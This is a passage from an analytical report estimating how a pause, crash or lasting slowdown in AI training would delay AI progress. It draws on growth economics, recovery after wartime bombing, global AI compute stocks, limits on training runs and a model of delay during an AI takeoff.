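The last term covers population growth (n), technology growth (g) and depreciation (δ), which together determine how much investment it takes just to keep *k* steady. If a disaster destroys capital, the amount needed to keep *k* steady falls in proportion. Output falls by less, because α is below 1, so investment exceeds replacement and the stock recovers. Near its normal level, the gap closes at a yearly rate of

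(1 − α) × (n + g + δ)

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the life of the equipment. With a capital share of one third:

- If growth and depreciation sum to 7% a year, as they might for a whole economy, the gap closes at 4.7% a year and halves in about 15 years.
- If they sum to 28%, as they might for short-lived chips, the gap closes at 18.7% a year and halves in under four years.

Short-lived equipment recovers faster because its owners replace much of it each year anyway. After a few years of normal purchases, it hardly matters how many of the old chips were lost. But AI probably depends more on equipment than the average industry, which would slow recovery. With a capital share of two thirds, the half-life in the second case is about seven years.

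If α equals 1, the gap never closes. This happens in one family of hysteresis models, in which each company's investment also adds to the knowledge of its whole industry. Extra capital then never becomes less productive, so capital earns no more than usual when it is scarce, and investors have no special reason to replace what the economy lost.

The bombing of Japan in the Second World War is the best-known test of recovery from physical destruction. American bombers destroyed about half the built-up area of the typical targeted city. Davis and Weinstein (2002) followed the populations of 303 Japanese cities, most of which the bombing had hardly touched. They compared each city's population growth after 1947 with the wartime population change predicted from its deaths and destroyed buildings. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the damage was permanent, and −1 that cities fully regained their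 relative size.

Davis and Weinstein got −1.05 for growth up to 1960. After they allowed for prewar growth, the result was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so the typical city recovered within 15 to 20 years. Government rebuilding money had only a small effect. In later work on 114 cities, they found that a city typically regained even the specific industries it had before.

These results concern each city's size relative to the others, so they can't show whether Japan as a whole returned to its earlier path. They also depend on what the bombs left intact. People who had fled could return, the rest of the country could send workers and goods, and firms still knew how to make their products. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, bombed West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did, but the pattern differed in East Germany. Physical capital seems to return when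 the people and institutions around it survive and someone has a reason to rebuild.

### Why lost research may not return

Research has no such built-in recovery in many growth models. In these models, companies' research spending determines the percentage by which technology improves each year. Suppose technology normally improves by 3% a year but improves by only 1% a year during a two-year slump. It then stays about 4% below its old path, even after research returns to normal. To catch up, companies would have to do more research than usual, and in these models they have no particular reason to. Cerra and colleagues doubt that governments could easily raise innovation above normal to make up for a recession's losses.

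Research spending tends to fall when output does, partly because companies find it harder to borrow. Some economists have suggested that recessions could instead increase research, because companies with little to produce would move idle staff into it.

*Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* (Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues, 2019) examines the aftermath of the 2001 and 2008 recessions. American companies cut their research spending both times, and the cut after 2001 was larger relative to economic activity. By 2002, 19 of the 29 sectors with substantial research budgets had cut them, including cuts of about 20% each in computers and software. Companies also became slower to adopt existing technology. In Britain, the average speed at which three internet technologies spread fell by about three-quarters during the 2008–2009 downturn.

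Between 2005 and 2015, American productivity fell about 8 percentage points behind its trend. In one model, weaker research and slower adoption account for about 6 of those points. The decline from 2005 to 2007 predates the 2008 crash and came mainly from research that yielded fewer new technologies for the money. The financial shock caused nearly all of the later decline in the part of productivity that depends on research and adoption.

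Slow adoption was the main problem after 2008, and it left behind something like an overhang. In the model, the stock of existing technologies that companies hadn't yet adopted reached its highest level in the whole period. Anzoategui and colleagues expected productivity growth to pick up if a stronger economy led companies to adopt them. After a crash, companies can still adopt inventions they put off using, but that doesn't replace the inventions people would have worked on if the crash hadn't happened.

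Economists dispute how much of the lasting damage from recessions comes from lost research. In *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (2025), Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues found that recessions caused by permanent falls in demand reduced employment and investment for good but left output per worker largely unchanged. The least productive workers suffered most, through long-term unemployment or by leaving the labour force. If lost research were the main cause, output per worker should also have fallen. Lasting damage isn't inevitable either. Anzoategui and colleagues note that output rebounded quickly after the 1981–1982 recession, with no visible harm to productivity. They credit this largely to aggressive government and central bank policy.

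### What a crash would do to AI

A crash in AI investment would remove funding, chip orders and confidence at once. Existing data centres would mostly survive, perhaps under new owners, as fibre networks did after the telecoms crash. The stock of chips could then recover fairly quickly by the standards of other capital. But the half-life of under four years assumes that people keep investing the same share of income, so this recovery would begin only when investors returned.

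A crash would hurt some AI developers more than others. Cerra and colleagues cite a study by Duval, Hong and Timmer (2020) of companies that entered the 2008 crisis with weak finances. These companies cut research and similar investment more than others, applied for fewer patents, and had persistently slower productivity growth. An AI developer that needs new funding every year would be in a similar position, while one owned by a profitable company could keep its researchers and rent chips cheaply to run more experiments. The crash would then harm the whole field's research less than the average developer's.

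The delay caused by a loss depends on how fast the thing lost was growing. The table uses the losses that Cerra and Saxena found, plus a much larger one. It compares an economy that grows 2% a year with a stock of AI chips whose computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, as it recently did. The delays are calculated on the assumption that growth returns to its old rate immediately after the loss.

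| Permanent loss | Delay at 2% growth a year | Delay at 2.6-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 years | 20 days |
| 10% | 5.3 years | 40 days |
| 15% | 8.2 years | 2 months |
| 50% | 35 years | 9 months |

A permanent loss that is very serious for a national economy would hardly matter for AI if rapid growth resumed. Even losing half of all computing power would delay progress by only nine months. How long investment stayed low and how fast it grew afterwards would matter much more. Two years without growth in total computing power would delay progress by two years, and if investors then paid to double it only once a year, the delay would keep growing.

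The same reasoning applies to algorithms. If progress runs at half speed for two years, developers end up one year behind, and they stay one year behind unless progress later runs faster than usual. Developers could more easily catch up on methods that were publicly known but that nobody had the money to try, like the technologies that went unadopted after 2008.

It is also unclear which trend AI investment would rejoin. Cerra and Saxena found that growth forecasts were too optimistic before financial crises. If a crash happened because investors had overestimated what AI companies would earn, spending would have had to slow eventually anyway. Measuring the delay against the pre-crash path would then overstate the crash's effect, because some of the expected progress would have been late even without it.

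### What investors do while they wait for a restart

A legal pause doesn't have to cause the same loss of confidence. Investors learn from a crash that customers may not pay as much as they had hoped, but they learn little about demand from a ban on training. If they expect the ban to end, they can keep their money ready or build in advance. Nobody has observed AI investors during a long pause, so researchers have to infer the effect of such beliefs from other cases.

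Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that Hiroshima's destroyed centre was again the city's main hub within five years of the atomic bombing. Advantages such as altitude and access to water didn't explain this. In their model, people wanted to live and work in the centre because they expected others to do so, but the centre could also have failed to recover if nobody had expected it to. They suggest that government plans, property rights, the tram network and popular talk of rebuilding may have helped people to expect a recovery.

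The evidence is indirect, because Takeda and Yamagishi didn't observe what people expected and couldn't rule out unmeasured advantages of the old centre. Davis and Weinstein looked for signs of more than one possible outcome when they compared whole cities, and found none. Still, investment in AI similarly depends on expectations. A new data centre is worth more if power companies build connections for it and chip makers keep enough capacity to fill it, and they will do this only if they expect customers.

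A calculation shows how sensitive investment could be to beliefs about the restart. Suppose a data centre building costs $100 million, earns nothing during the pause and will be worth $150 million when training resumes. Investors want a return of 15% a year.

- If they are sure that training will resume in two years, the building is worth $113 million to them today, and they build it.
- If they expect to wait four years, it is worth $86 million, and they don't.
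- If they expect a two-year wait but see a one-in-three chance that training never resumes, it is worth $76 million, and again they don't.

Income from inference would raise all three figures. The restart date may hardly matter for a building that can serve existing models.

Investors would have more reason to delay chip purchases than construction. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, the same money will buy about 2.2 times as much computing power in two years. Someone who wanted chips only for future training would secure land and power during the pause and buy the chips near the end. The overhang would then consist partly of cash and empty buildings, and developers would all try to order chips at about the same time.

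A fixed end date would make it easy for investors to plan capacity for the end of a pause. If the pause ended only when regulators judged that training was safe, investors who wanted to be ready would have to pay for idle capacity for an unknown time. If governments then extended the pause more than once, more investors would probably conclude that it was permanent. Spending on future training could fall nearly as far as in a crash, even while chips for inference continued to sell. A credible announcement that the pause was about to end could bring much of that money back quickly, whereas after a crash investors would probably wait for AI companies' earnings to recover.

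## How far training can jump once a restriction is lifted

A developer may have investors, staff and better methods ready when a restriction ends, but its connected chips limit how large a model it can train. The world has far more AI chips than anyone uses for a single model, but most of them couldn't join the same training run, which reduces the room for a sudden jump.

### Installed compute and the largest run

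Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100 equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed with that of an H100, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. Chip companies had sold about 16 million H100 equivalents by the autumn of 2025 and 20 million by the end of that year. At the growth rate of 2.6 times a year in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, they had sold about 42 million by the autumn of 2026. Most of these should be running by the start of 2027, since new chips take up to a few months to install.

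The largest run with a public estimate is the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform up to 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the low precision now common in training. If a run achieves 30% of that peak, which is an assumption, one H100 performs

2 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10^21 operations

in three months. Grok 4 therefore needed the equivalent of about 107,000 H100s for three months.

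| Group of chips | Date | Million H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in operation | Start of 2027 | 42 |
| All chips used by OpenAI | End of 2025 | 1.7 |
| Colossus 2, xAI's largest data centre | Planned size | 1.4 |
| Chips needed for Grok 4 in three months | 2025 | 0.1 |

In the time it took to train Grok 4, the world's chips could do about 400 times as much computation as that run used. But developers have published little about their largest models since early 2025, and some have probably done larger training runs. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, as in Epoch AI's data, they would reach about 5.6 × 10^27 operations by the start of 2027, and the world's chips could do about 35 times as much. The true multiple may lie between 35 and 400, because a shortage of chips made very large runs unattractive in 2025.

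### Why the world's chips can't join one run

The most obvious obstacle to a large jump is that AI compute is spread across many sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre, but at its planned size it would hold about 3% of the world's AI compute. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks together hold an estimated 44%, an average of around 200,000 H100 equivalents each. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

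Developers can spread a training run over several sites, but the links between sites are slower than those inside a building. They would also struggle to combine different kinds of chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of total compute, and most of the rest comes from Google and Amazon, which use their own networks and software.

Most AI developers don't own the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rented. Even a developer with a rich parent company can't use all the compute its parent owns. Google, for instance, rents out much of its compute and uses more for its own products. But compute can change hands quickly through rental contracts. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. After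 a pause, a developer with enough money could rent a rival's cluster instead of building one.

Chips that serve customers are also hard to return to training. Inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If training stopped for two years, companies would probably use many of the idle chips for inference. To train on those chips again, a company would have to turn customers away or serve them with other chips.

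### Building more, before or after the restart

A developer that needs a larger cluster depends on a long chain of suppliers. Factories make the processors, and packaging plants join them to fast memory in a single module. A shortage of packaging or memory can therefore hold up processors that are already finished. Meanwhile, someone has to build the data centre and either secure a grid connection or build power plants.

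The next table shows when this work could happen. The lead times for factories, power and buildings are rough because they vary widely between projects.

| Step | Typical lead time | During a training pause | During a limit on chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chip factories | Several years | Possible if inference pays for them | Mostly has to wait |
| More packaging and memory | A year or more | Possible if inference pays for it | Mostly has to wait |
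| Power and grid connection | Often years | Possible | Possible |
| Data centre construction | Months to two years | Possible | Possible |
| Installing delivered chips | Weeks to three months | Possible, for inference | Only for chips made before the limit |
| Moving customers to other chips | Depends on contracts | Has to wait | Possible |
| Tests at full scale | Weeks to months | Has to wait | Possible on existing chips |

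Expansion can be much faster when factories and power are already in place. The computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled in one quarter of 2026, partly because newer chips replaced older ones. Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100 equivalents in under six months. Installation has also sped up. At the cloud company CoreWeave, it took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

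The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled only every ten months, because newer chips do more with each watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system of 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. A developer would need to secure the power and buildings for such a system years in advance, so it could hardly start on one after a pause and have it running within months.

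A training pause doesn't stop this preparation, as long as investors will pay for it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which models bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, predicted in 2025 that the world would have 100 million H100 equivalents by December 2027. The world is expected to have 42 million at the start of 2027, which would grow to about 109 million a year later at the recent rate, so supply has roughly kept up with the forecast.

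### Communication between chips

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and update the model before the next step begins. A larger cluster can divide the batch, the model's layers or the calculations within a layer among more chips. But as each chip's share of the work gets smaller, the chip spends more of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated when this waiting becomes a serious problem. For a three-month run on H100s, they found that:

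- Above about 2 × 10^28 operations, the chips lose efficiency noticeably. They fall below 80% of the speed that a single chip can sustain.
- For "sparse" models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, this happens at about 7 × 10^28.
- With specialised high-speed links between groups of chips, a run could reach about 10^30 before delays in communication started to cause losses.
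- Above about 2 × 10^31, the run can't finish in three months however many chips the developer adds.

The last limit exists because the chips must do some work in order. They can't start a new step before finishing the last one, or calculate a layer before the one beneath it. In their model, the largest possible run, in operations, is

(3/160) × (b/L × t/τ)²

Here b is the batch size, L is the number of layers, t is the length of the run, and τ is the shortest time a chip needs to do one calculation and exchange the result. The researchers assume batches of 4 million tokens (words or parts of words), 100 layers and a τ of 9 millionths of a second. The square appears because a model twice as large also needs about twice as much text, so it takes four times as much computation. A run that lasts twice as long can therefore use four times as much computation. Squaring also magnifies small errors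 in the assumptions, and the researchers consider the result accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred.

Larger batches would relax these limits because more chips could work at once. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to improve the model, but beyond some size the extra accuracy hardly helps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the largest useful batch grows with the sixth root of training compute. Researchers at DeepSeek found that it grew roughly with the cube root, which would raise the 2 × 10^28 limit to 3 × 10^33. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that figure rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models were small for the amount of text they trained on.

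Money and buildings will probably run out before these limits matter. A three-month run of 2 × 10^28 operations would take about 4.3 million H100 equivalents, three times the planned size of Colossus 2. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 operations would cost over a trillion dollars. The calculations also leave out chip failures, which already often interrupt large runs.

### The length of a run

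Without more chips, a developer can do more computation by training for longer. But a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so at some point it makes more sense to wait. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, and the developer has a fixed deadline, the best length for the run is 1/g. With Epoch AI's median rates for price-performance and algorithms,

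1 / ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 0.71 years

or about 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers would then need to add chips faster to keep up the same growth.

The limit is shorter if algorithms improve faster. It falls to 5.7 months if they improve sixfold a year, the newer frontier estimate by Ho and colleagues. A developer might then have even less reason to begin a long training run straight after a pause, because the first months of testing could reveal several improvements it would want to include.

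*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, based on research from 2023, questions whether developers reason this way. In a dataset of 95 runs, the longest lasted six months, which fits most versions of Epoch AI's model. But the average run used a type of chip that was about two and a half years old, and there was little sign that developers traded a longer run for better hardware. Researchers connected with EleutherAI also said they didn't usually plan around future chips. The model therefore gives a plausible upper limit on run length but describes past decisions poorly. Developers can also sometimes change hardware or methods partway through a run, which reduces the disadvantage of starting early.

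### Tests on the way up

A developer that had trained nothing large for two years would probably run some intermediate tests before its largest run. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a 25-fold jump would skip two years of the experience that developers normally gain between runs.

These tests needn't take long if the large cluster is ready. A run with a fifth of the computation takes about a fifth of the time on the same chips. Before a six-month run, tests at one twenty-fifth and one fifth of its size would take about one week and five weeks. Failed tests would add time, and a team out of practice would probably have more of them. If the full cluster were still under construction, the developer could run the tests on the finished part, but they would take longer and reveal less about how the whole cluster behaves.

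### The first run after a two-year pause

If a pause on frontier training lasted from the start of 2027 to the start of 2029 and installed compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the world's stock would rise from 42 million H100 equivalents to about 284 million. That growth would require much more investment. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026. With chips improving 49% a year, investment would have to reach nearly $3 trillion in 2028 to keep sales growing at their recent rate.

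The table compares two developers that restart on the first day. In the generous case, the largest site has kept doubling every seven months, and the developer can use all of it. In the strict case, nobody has built a site larger than Colossus 2's planned size, and customers need half of its chips. Both runs achieve 30% of peak speed.

| | Generous limits | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Largest site, million H100 equivalents | 15 | 1.4 |
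| Share used for the run | All | Half |
| Time to free the chips | None | 3 months |
| Intermediate tests | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| Length of the main run | 6 months | 3 months |
| Total time after the restart | About 7.5 months | 9 months |
| Size of the run, in operations | 1.4 × 10^29 | 3.3 × 10^27 |
| Compared with Grok 4 | 280 times | 7 times |
| Compared with the trend for early 2027 | 25 times | 0.6 times |

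In the generous case, the first training run after the pause is as large as the trend would have reached by 2029 without one. In the strict case, it is smaller than the trend predicts for the start of the pause. The world's chip stock is the same in both cases, so its growth alone is a poor predictor of the jump. If the largest site in the strict case had grown at the same rate as the world's chip stock, the run would have been about 2.2 × 10^28 operations, or four times what the trend predicts for early 2027.

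The generous case would be difficult to achieve. If power capacity at the largest site also followed its trend, the site would need five to six gigawatts, enough for over four million average American homes. Six months on 15 million H100 equivalents would cost almost $200 billion at the 2026 rent of nearly $3 an hour, or about $90 billion if rents fell in proportion to improvements in price-performance. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in all of 2026. Communication between chips would also somewhat reduce efficiency for a dense model on H100-style networks, though a sparse model would probably avoid this.

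A halt to training would make sites this large less attractive to build. Small groups of chips can serve most users, so an inference company doesn't need 15 million H100 equivalents in one place. It might still put many chips together where power is cheap, but it could save money by leaving out the fast network that training requires. Investors who expected the pause to end soon might pay for that network anyway.

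A developer in the strict case could still move towards the generous one. At the past rate of growth, expanding a site from 1.4 million to 15 million would take about two years. The developer could get there sooner by buying chips from inference companies or linking several of their sites, if the buildings had enough power. The jump would then happen over several increasingly large runs instead of one.

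### Gains that don't need a new large run

Developers could also improve their products without training a new model from scratch. They could start reinforcement learning on a saved model the first day after a halt, using practice tasks collected during the halt. Much of this work is running copies of the model on tasks and scoring the results. The copies don't have to exchange data as often as chips in an ordinary training run, so chips at several sites could contribute. It is unclear how much another round would add after a pause, especially if the saved model had already had a lot of this training.

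Better inference can help even sooner. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out many steps to finish a task, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, capacity would grow 21-fold in two years, and developers could use it to run more copies or let each copy work for longer. Most of this gain would arrive gradually during the pause, unless the pause restricted inference itself, in which case it would come at the end.

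Many of the methods accumulated during the pause would need a new training run, but not necessarily a larger one. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that a developer can use a gain in efficiency either to train a better model or to train an equally good one faster. If two years of research had made training six times as efficient, a developer could reproduce a model that originally took three months in about two weeks on the same chips. If it instead used the gain to train a stronger model, the strict run of 3.3 × 10^27 operations would be equivalent to about 2 × 10^28 operations with the old methods, more than three times the early-2027 trend.

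While still testing methods for its next large model, a developer could introduce better prompts and tools within days and then begin reinforcement learning. Customers might therefore see several improvements before the first large training run finished.

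## How much delay is left after a pause: the quantitative models

A pause delays some capabilities much more than others because developers recover the lost time gradually. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has derived a formula that gives any capability's new arrival date from its original date and the pause's start and length.

### The model and its formula

The model covers a takeoff from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Without a pause, the takeoff lasts 18 months. That figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group chose it "for the sake of example". Its members' median forecasts for the start of such a takeoff range from 2027 to 2030.

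Capability F rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(x × K)

K is the lab's compute, x is the share of it used to make models more capable, and φ(F) is how much the lab's best model helps with the research. Gan assumes that this help grows tenfold over the takeoff and that compute doubles every six months, whatever the lab does. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so the speed at a given level of capability doubles every 12 months.

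The formula follows in three steps:

1. Getting from one level of capability to a higher one takes a fixed amount of research, however long the lab spends on it.
2. The research a lab has completed by month t is proportional to e^(γt) − 1, where γ = ln 2 / 12, or about 0.058 a month.
3. A pause removes the research that the lab would have done in those months, so the lab has to do the same amount later.

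With all dates in months since the takeoff began, this gives

e^(γ × new date) = e^(γ × old date) + e^(γ × start) × (e^(γ × length) − 1)

Pausing for the first 12 months leaves a residual delay of only 5.2 months, because the lab replaces a year of slow early research with about five months of faster later research. If the research of the first 12 months counts as one unit, the next 12 months produce two units, because the lab then works twice as fast. Finishing the takeoff takes 1.83 units, which an uninterrupted lab completes in month 18. A lab that pauses for the first 12 months loses one unit, so it finishes when an uninterrupted lab would have completed 2.83 units, in month 23.2.

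A pause of the same length that starts in month 12 removes two units instead of one. The takeoff ends in month 27.3, a residual delay of 9.3 months. If compute didn't grow at all, every month of research would be worth the same and the delay would be the full 12 months. Gan reports the 5.2-month delay himself, and the other delays here are calculated from his formula.

The help that AI gives with research, φ(F), doesn't appear in the formula. The lab resumes with the same model it had when it stopped, so this help continues from where it left off. It affects when each capability was due in the first place, but not how late a capability with a given due date will be. The residual delay depends only on the length of the pause, the growth of research speed and the time *d* between the start of the pause and the due date:

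residual delay = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γ × length) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

### Why the next milestone is always fully late

For a capability that was about to arrive when the pause began, *d* is zero and the formula gives a delay equal to the full length of the pause, because the lab can't reach the milestone until it restarts. Only later milestones benefit from the faster research after the restart. With a 12-month pause at the start, the halfway point on Gan's capability scale arrives in month 21.1 instead of 15.1, six months late, and the end of the takeoff is 5.2 months late.

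In a race, a rival that needs a year to catch up with a paused leader can use a 14-month pause to overtake it at the level where the leader stopped, even if the leader would have finished the takeoff less than seven months late. Gan therefore measures the downside of a pause by the largest delay it causes to any milestone, which is always the length of the pause.

Longer pauses also leave a larger share of the lost time unrecovered. For a pause at the start of the takeoff, the final milestone is:

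- 2.4 months late after a pause of six months (40% of the pause)
- 5.2 months late after one year (44%)
- 12.5 months late after two years (52%)
- 43 months late after five years (72%)

The final milestone was due in month 18, so after a five-year pause it is already 42 months late when training resumes. Under the formula, it arrives about one month after that, which isn't realistic because a single frontier training run can take several months. For long pauses, the formula is most useful as a lower limit on the delay.

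### What the 5.2 months depend on

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Every pause lasts 12 months and, unless noted, begins at the start of the takeoff. The figures are calculated from Gan's equations.

| Assumption | Residual delay of the final milestone, in months |
|---|---|
| Original scenario | 5.2 |
| Takeoff would have lasted 36 months | 2.0 |
| Takeoff would have lasted 9 months | 8.1 |
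| Pause starts in month 12 | 9.3 |
| Compute grows 2.6 times a year instead of 4 | 6.6 |
| Ten times the compute gives 2.1 times the research speed instead of 3.2 | 6.7 |
| Lab needs three more months to free its chips | 6.9 |
| Compute grows half as fast during the pause, then normally | 8.4 |
| Compute doesn't grow during the pause, then grows normally | 12.0 |

The modeled delay depends most on what happens to compute during the pause. If companies stop adding chips, the lab resumes exactly where it stopped, and the pause delays the final milestone by its full length. The delay also depends heavily on the length of the takeoff. Gan cites takeoff forecasts with medians between 9 and 18 months, and one forecaster's 90th percentile is over 15 years. The same pause could therefore delay the final milestone by eight months or by almost nothing.

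The growth rate of compute has a smaller effect. Gan uses a doubling time of six months, which matches the growth in the computation used to train individual models since the early 2010s. Epoch AI estimates that installed compute has grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year. Using that figure instead adds 1.4 months to the delay.

Gan lists the assumption of fixed compute growth among the model's limits, and it is the most serious one for estimating how much delay is left after a pause. The assumption is reasonable if demand for inference keeps companies buying chips, as it might under a cap on training runs. But it fits a financial crash or a limit on chip production poorly, so the bottom rows of the table are more realistic for those cases.

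The model also assumes that capability stays frozen during the pause and that the lab gains only more chips. The AI Futures Project points out that even if companies had to spend all their compute on serving customers, they could still produce training data for later and their staff could make inference more efficient. If research continued at half its usual effort during the pause and the lab could apply all the results on the first day after it, the residual delay would fall from 5.2 months to about three.

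Most of the inputs are judgements, as Gan acknowledges. Nobody has measured how much an AI that automates software engineering would speed up research, because nobody has observed a takeoff. The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals in less than a week. Gan's paper is also a single-author preprint, and Gan used AI software to help derive and check the algebra. The formula is short enough to check by hand, so errors in the algebra are less of a concern than the inputs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same equations to study agreements between countries, so it isn't independent support for the first paper.

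### A lasting slowdown in compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* covers a different kind of interruption, in which compute keeps growing but at a permanently lower rate. The researchers forecast the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, an organisation that tests these systems, calls this their "time horizon".

They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. As progress continues, new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, this gives

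growth of time horizon = a × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here a is the effect of extra training compute on the time horizon, λ measures how strongly research responds to more experiments, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The researchers estimate a at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. If a, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

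To estimate past growth, the researchers combined METR's data with OpenAI's research and training spending from 2018 to 2025. They took the spending figures from tax filings and Epoch AI and converted them into arithmetic operations. Compute and the time horizon both grew roughly exponentially, at nearly the same rate. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single value of *a* explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after they corrected for models trained on an inefficient amount of text.

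In OpenAI's spending forecasts, compute growth starts to slow around 2028, and the researchers assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate. The four-year delay is for AI that completes month-long tasks half the time. The delay is about two years for week-long tasks at the same reliability, and about seven years for month-long tasks completed 80% of the time.

A slowdown in growth delays more demanding milestones by longer, because more of the progress towards them takes place after it begins. It also delays a given task length by longer at 80% reliability than at 50%, because AI systems can already do longer tasks at 50% and so have further to go at 80% when the slowdown begins.

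The delays are sensitive to small changes in the model. In the data from the two families, extra compute seems to have less effect at larger scales. Allowing for this raised the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made much less difference. If compute growth halved while staff numbers kept rising, time-horizon growth would fall by 45% instead of 50%.

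The dates in the forecast are also becoming outdated. They are based on a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If the faster rate continues, AI systems will reach more of these milestones before compute growth slows, and the slowdown will delay those milestones little or not at all. The model also rules out a software intelligence explosion by assuming that algorithmic progress always needs more compute.

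### Why a slowdown and a pause have opposite patterns

A pause removes a fixed amount of research, which matters less as later research gets faster. A lasting slowdown removes more research every year, so the delay keeps growing. The table compares the delays for capabilities due at different times. The middle column shows the delay calculated from Gan's formula for a 12-month pause, and the right-hand column shows the delay calculated with the growth rate permanently halved.

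| Capability due, after the interruption starts | Delay from a one-year pause, in months | Delay from halved growth, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.3 | 6 |
| 1 year | 7.0 | 12 |
| 2 years | 3.9 | 24 |
| 3 years | 2.0 | 36 |

The pause causes the longer delay for a capability due within six months, while the slowdown does for anything due after a year or more. A government that wanted to delay a distant capability would gain more from slowing the growth of compute than from a short pause during which compute kept growing.

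The two models agree more closely than their headline delays suggest. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* doesn't model a pause, but its equations imply a similar pattern of catch-up. If developers paused research while their compute kept growing, training compute would return to its old path at the restart. Algorithms would start behind, but developers could run far more experiments than before the pause. The paper estimates that, when compute grows at its historical rate, algorithmic progress adjusts to a change in compute with a half-life of months.

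A financial crash could combine the two patterns. Research might stop or shrink for a year, then resume with investors willing to fund only half the old growth rate. The delay from the lost year would fade, but slower growth would keep adding more.

### The two-year example with slower inputs

The earlier example of two years of frozen spending can now include the evidence on each input. In that example, effective compute would have grown 8.1 times a year without the interruption. If an input improves by a factor f during the two years, it recovers

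12 × ln f / ln 8.1

months of the lost time. Better chips (a factor of 1.8) recover 3.4 months, and better algorithms (a factor of 9) recover 12.6. The remaining 8.0 months come back only if investors quadruple the budget to what it would have been without the interruption.

A developer probably wouldn't get the whole increase on the first day. Suppose it restarts with its old budget and then doubles the budget every six months, twice as fast as before, until the budget is back on its old path after two years. Chips and algorithms improve at their old rates after the restart. The table shows how many months the developer is behind the uninterrupted path.

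| During the two-year pause | At the restart | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms at full speed | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Chips at half speed | 9.7 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Chips don't improve | 11.4 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| Algorithms at half speed | 14.3 | 10.3 | 6.3 |
| Algorithms at quarter speed | 17.4 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| Chips and algorithms both at half speed | 16.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |

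The speed of algorithmic progress changes the result most. Slowing it from full speed to quarter speed adds 9.5 months of delay, which a later budget increase can't remove unless it takes the budget above its old path. A complete stop in chip improvement adds only 3.4 months, so the dispute over whether a pause would starve chip research affects the answer less than its prominence suggests. But the evidence is weakest for the more important number, the speed of algorithmic progress without large training runs.

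The budget has the second-largest effect, at 8.0 months, though investors can reverse it. But after a financial crash, a developer might restart with half its old budget, which would put it another four months behind.

Restarting can add to these delays, as freeing chips from customers and running intermediate tests could take six weeks to six months. This affects the first new capabilities most. Later ones lose little or no time if chips, algorithms and the budget keep improving during the tests, since the large run that follows can use all of those improvements. In the worst case, with little progress during the pause and a difficult restart, the first capability could be delayed by more than the two-year pause. Gan's formula doesn't allow for this, because the lab in his model returns to full-speed research at once.

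The example depends even more on algorithms if they improve faster. If efficiency normally grows sixfold a year, algorithms account for 15.4 of the 24 months, the budget for 6.0 and chips for 2.6. Halving the speed of algorithmic progress during the pause then adds 7.7 months instead of 6.3.

### Whether the delay fades by itself

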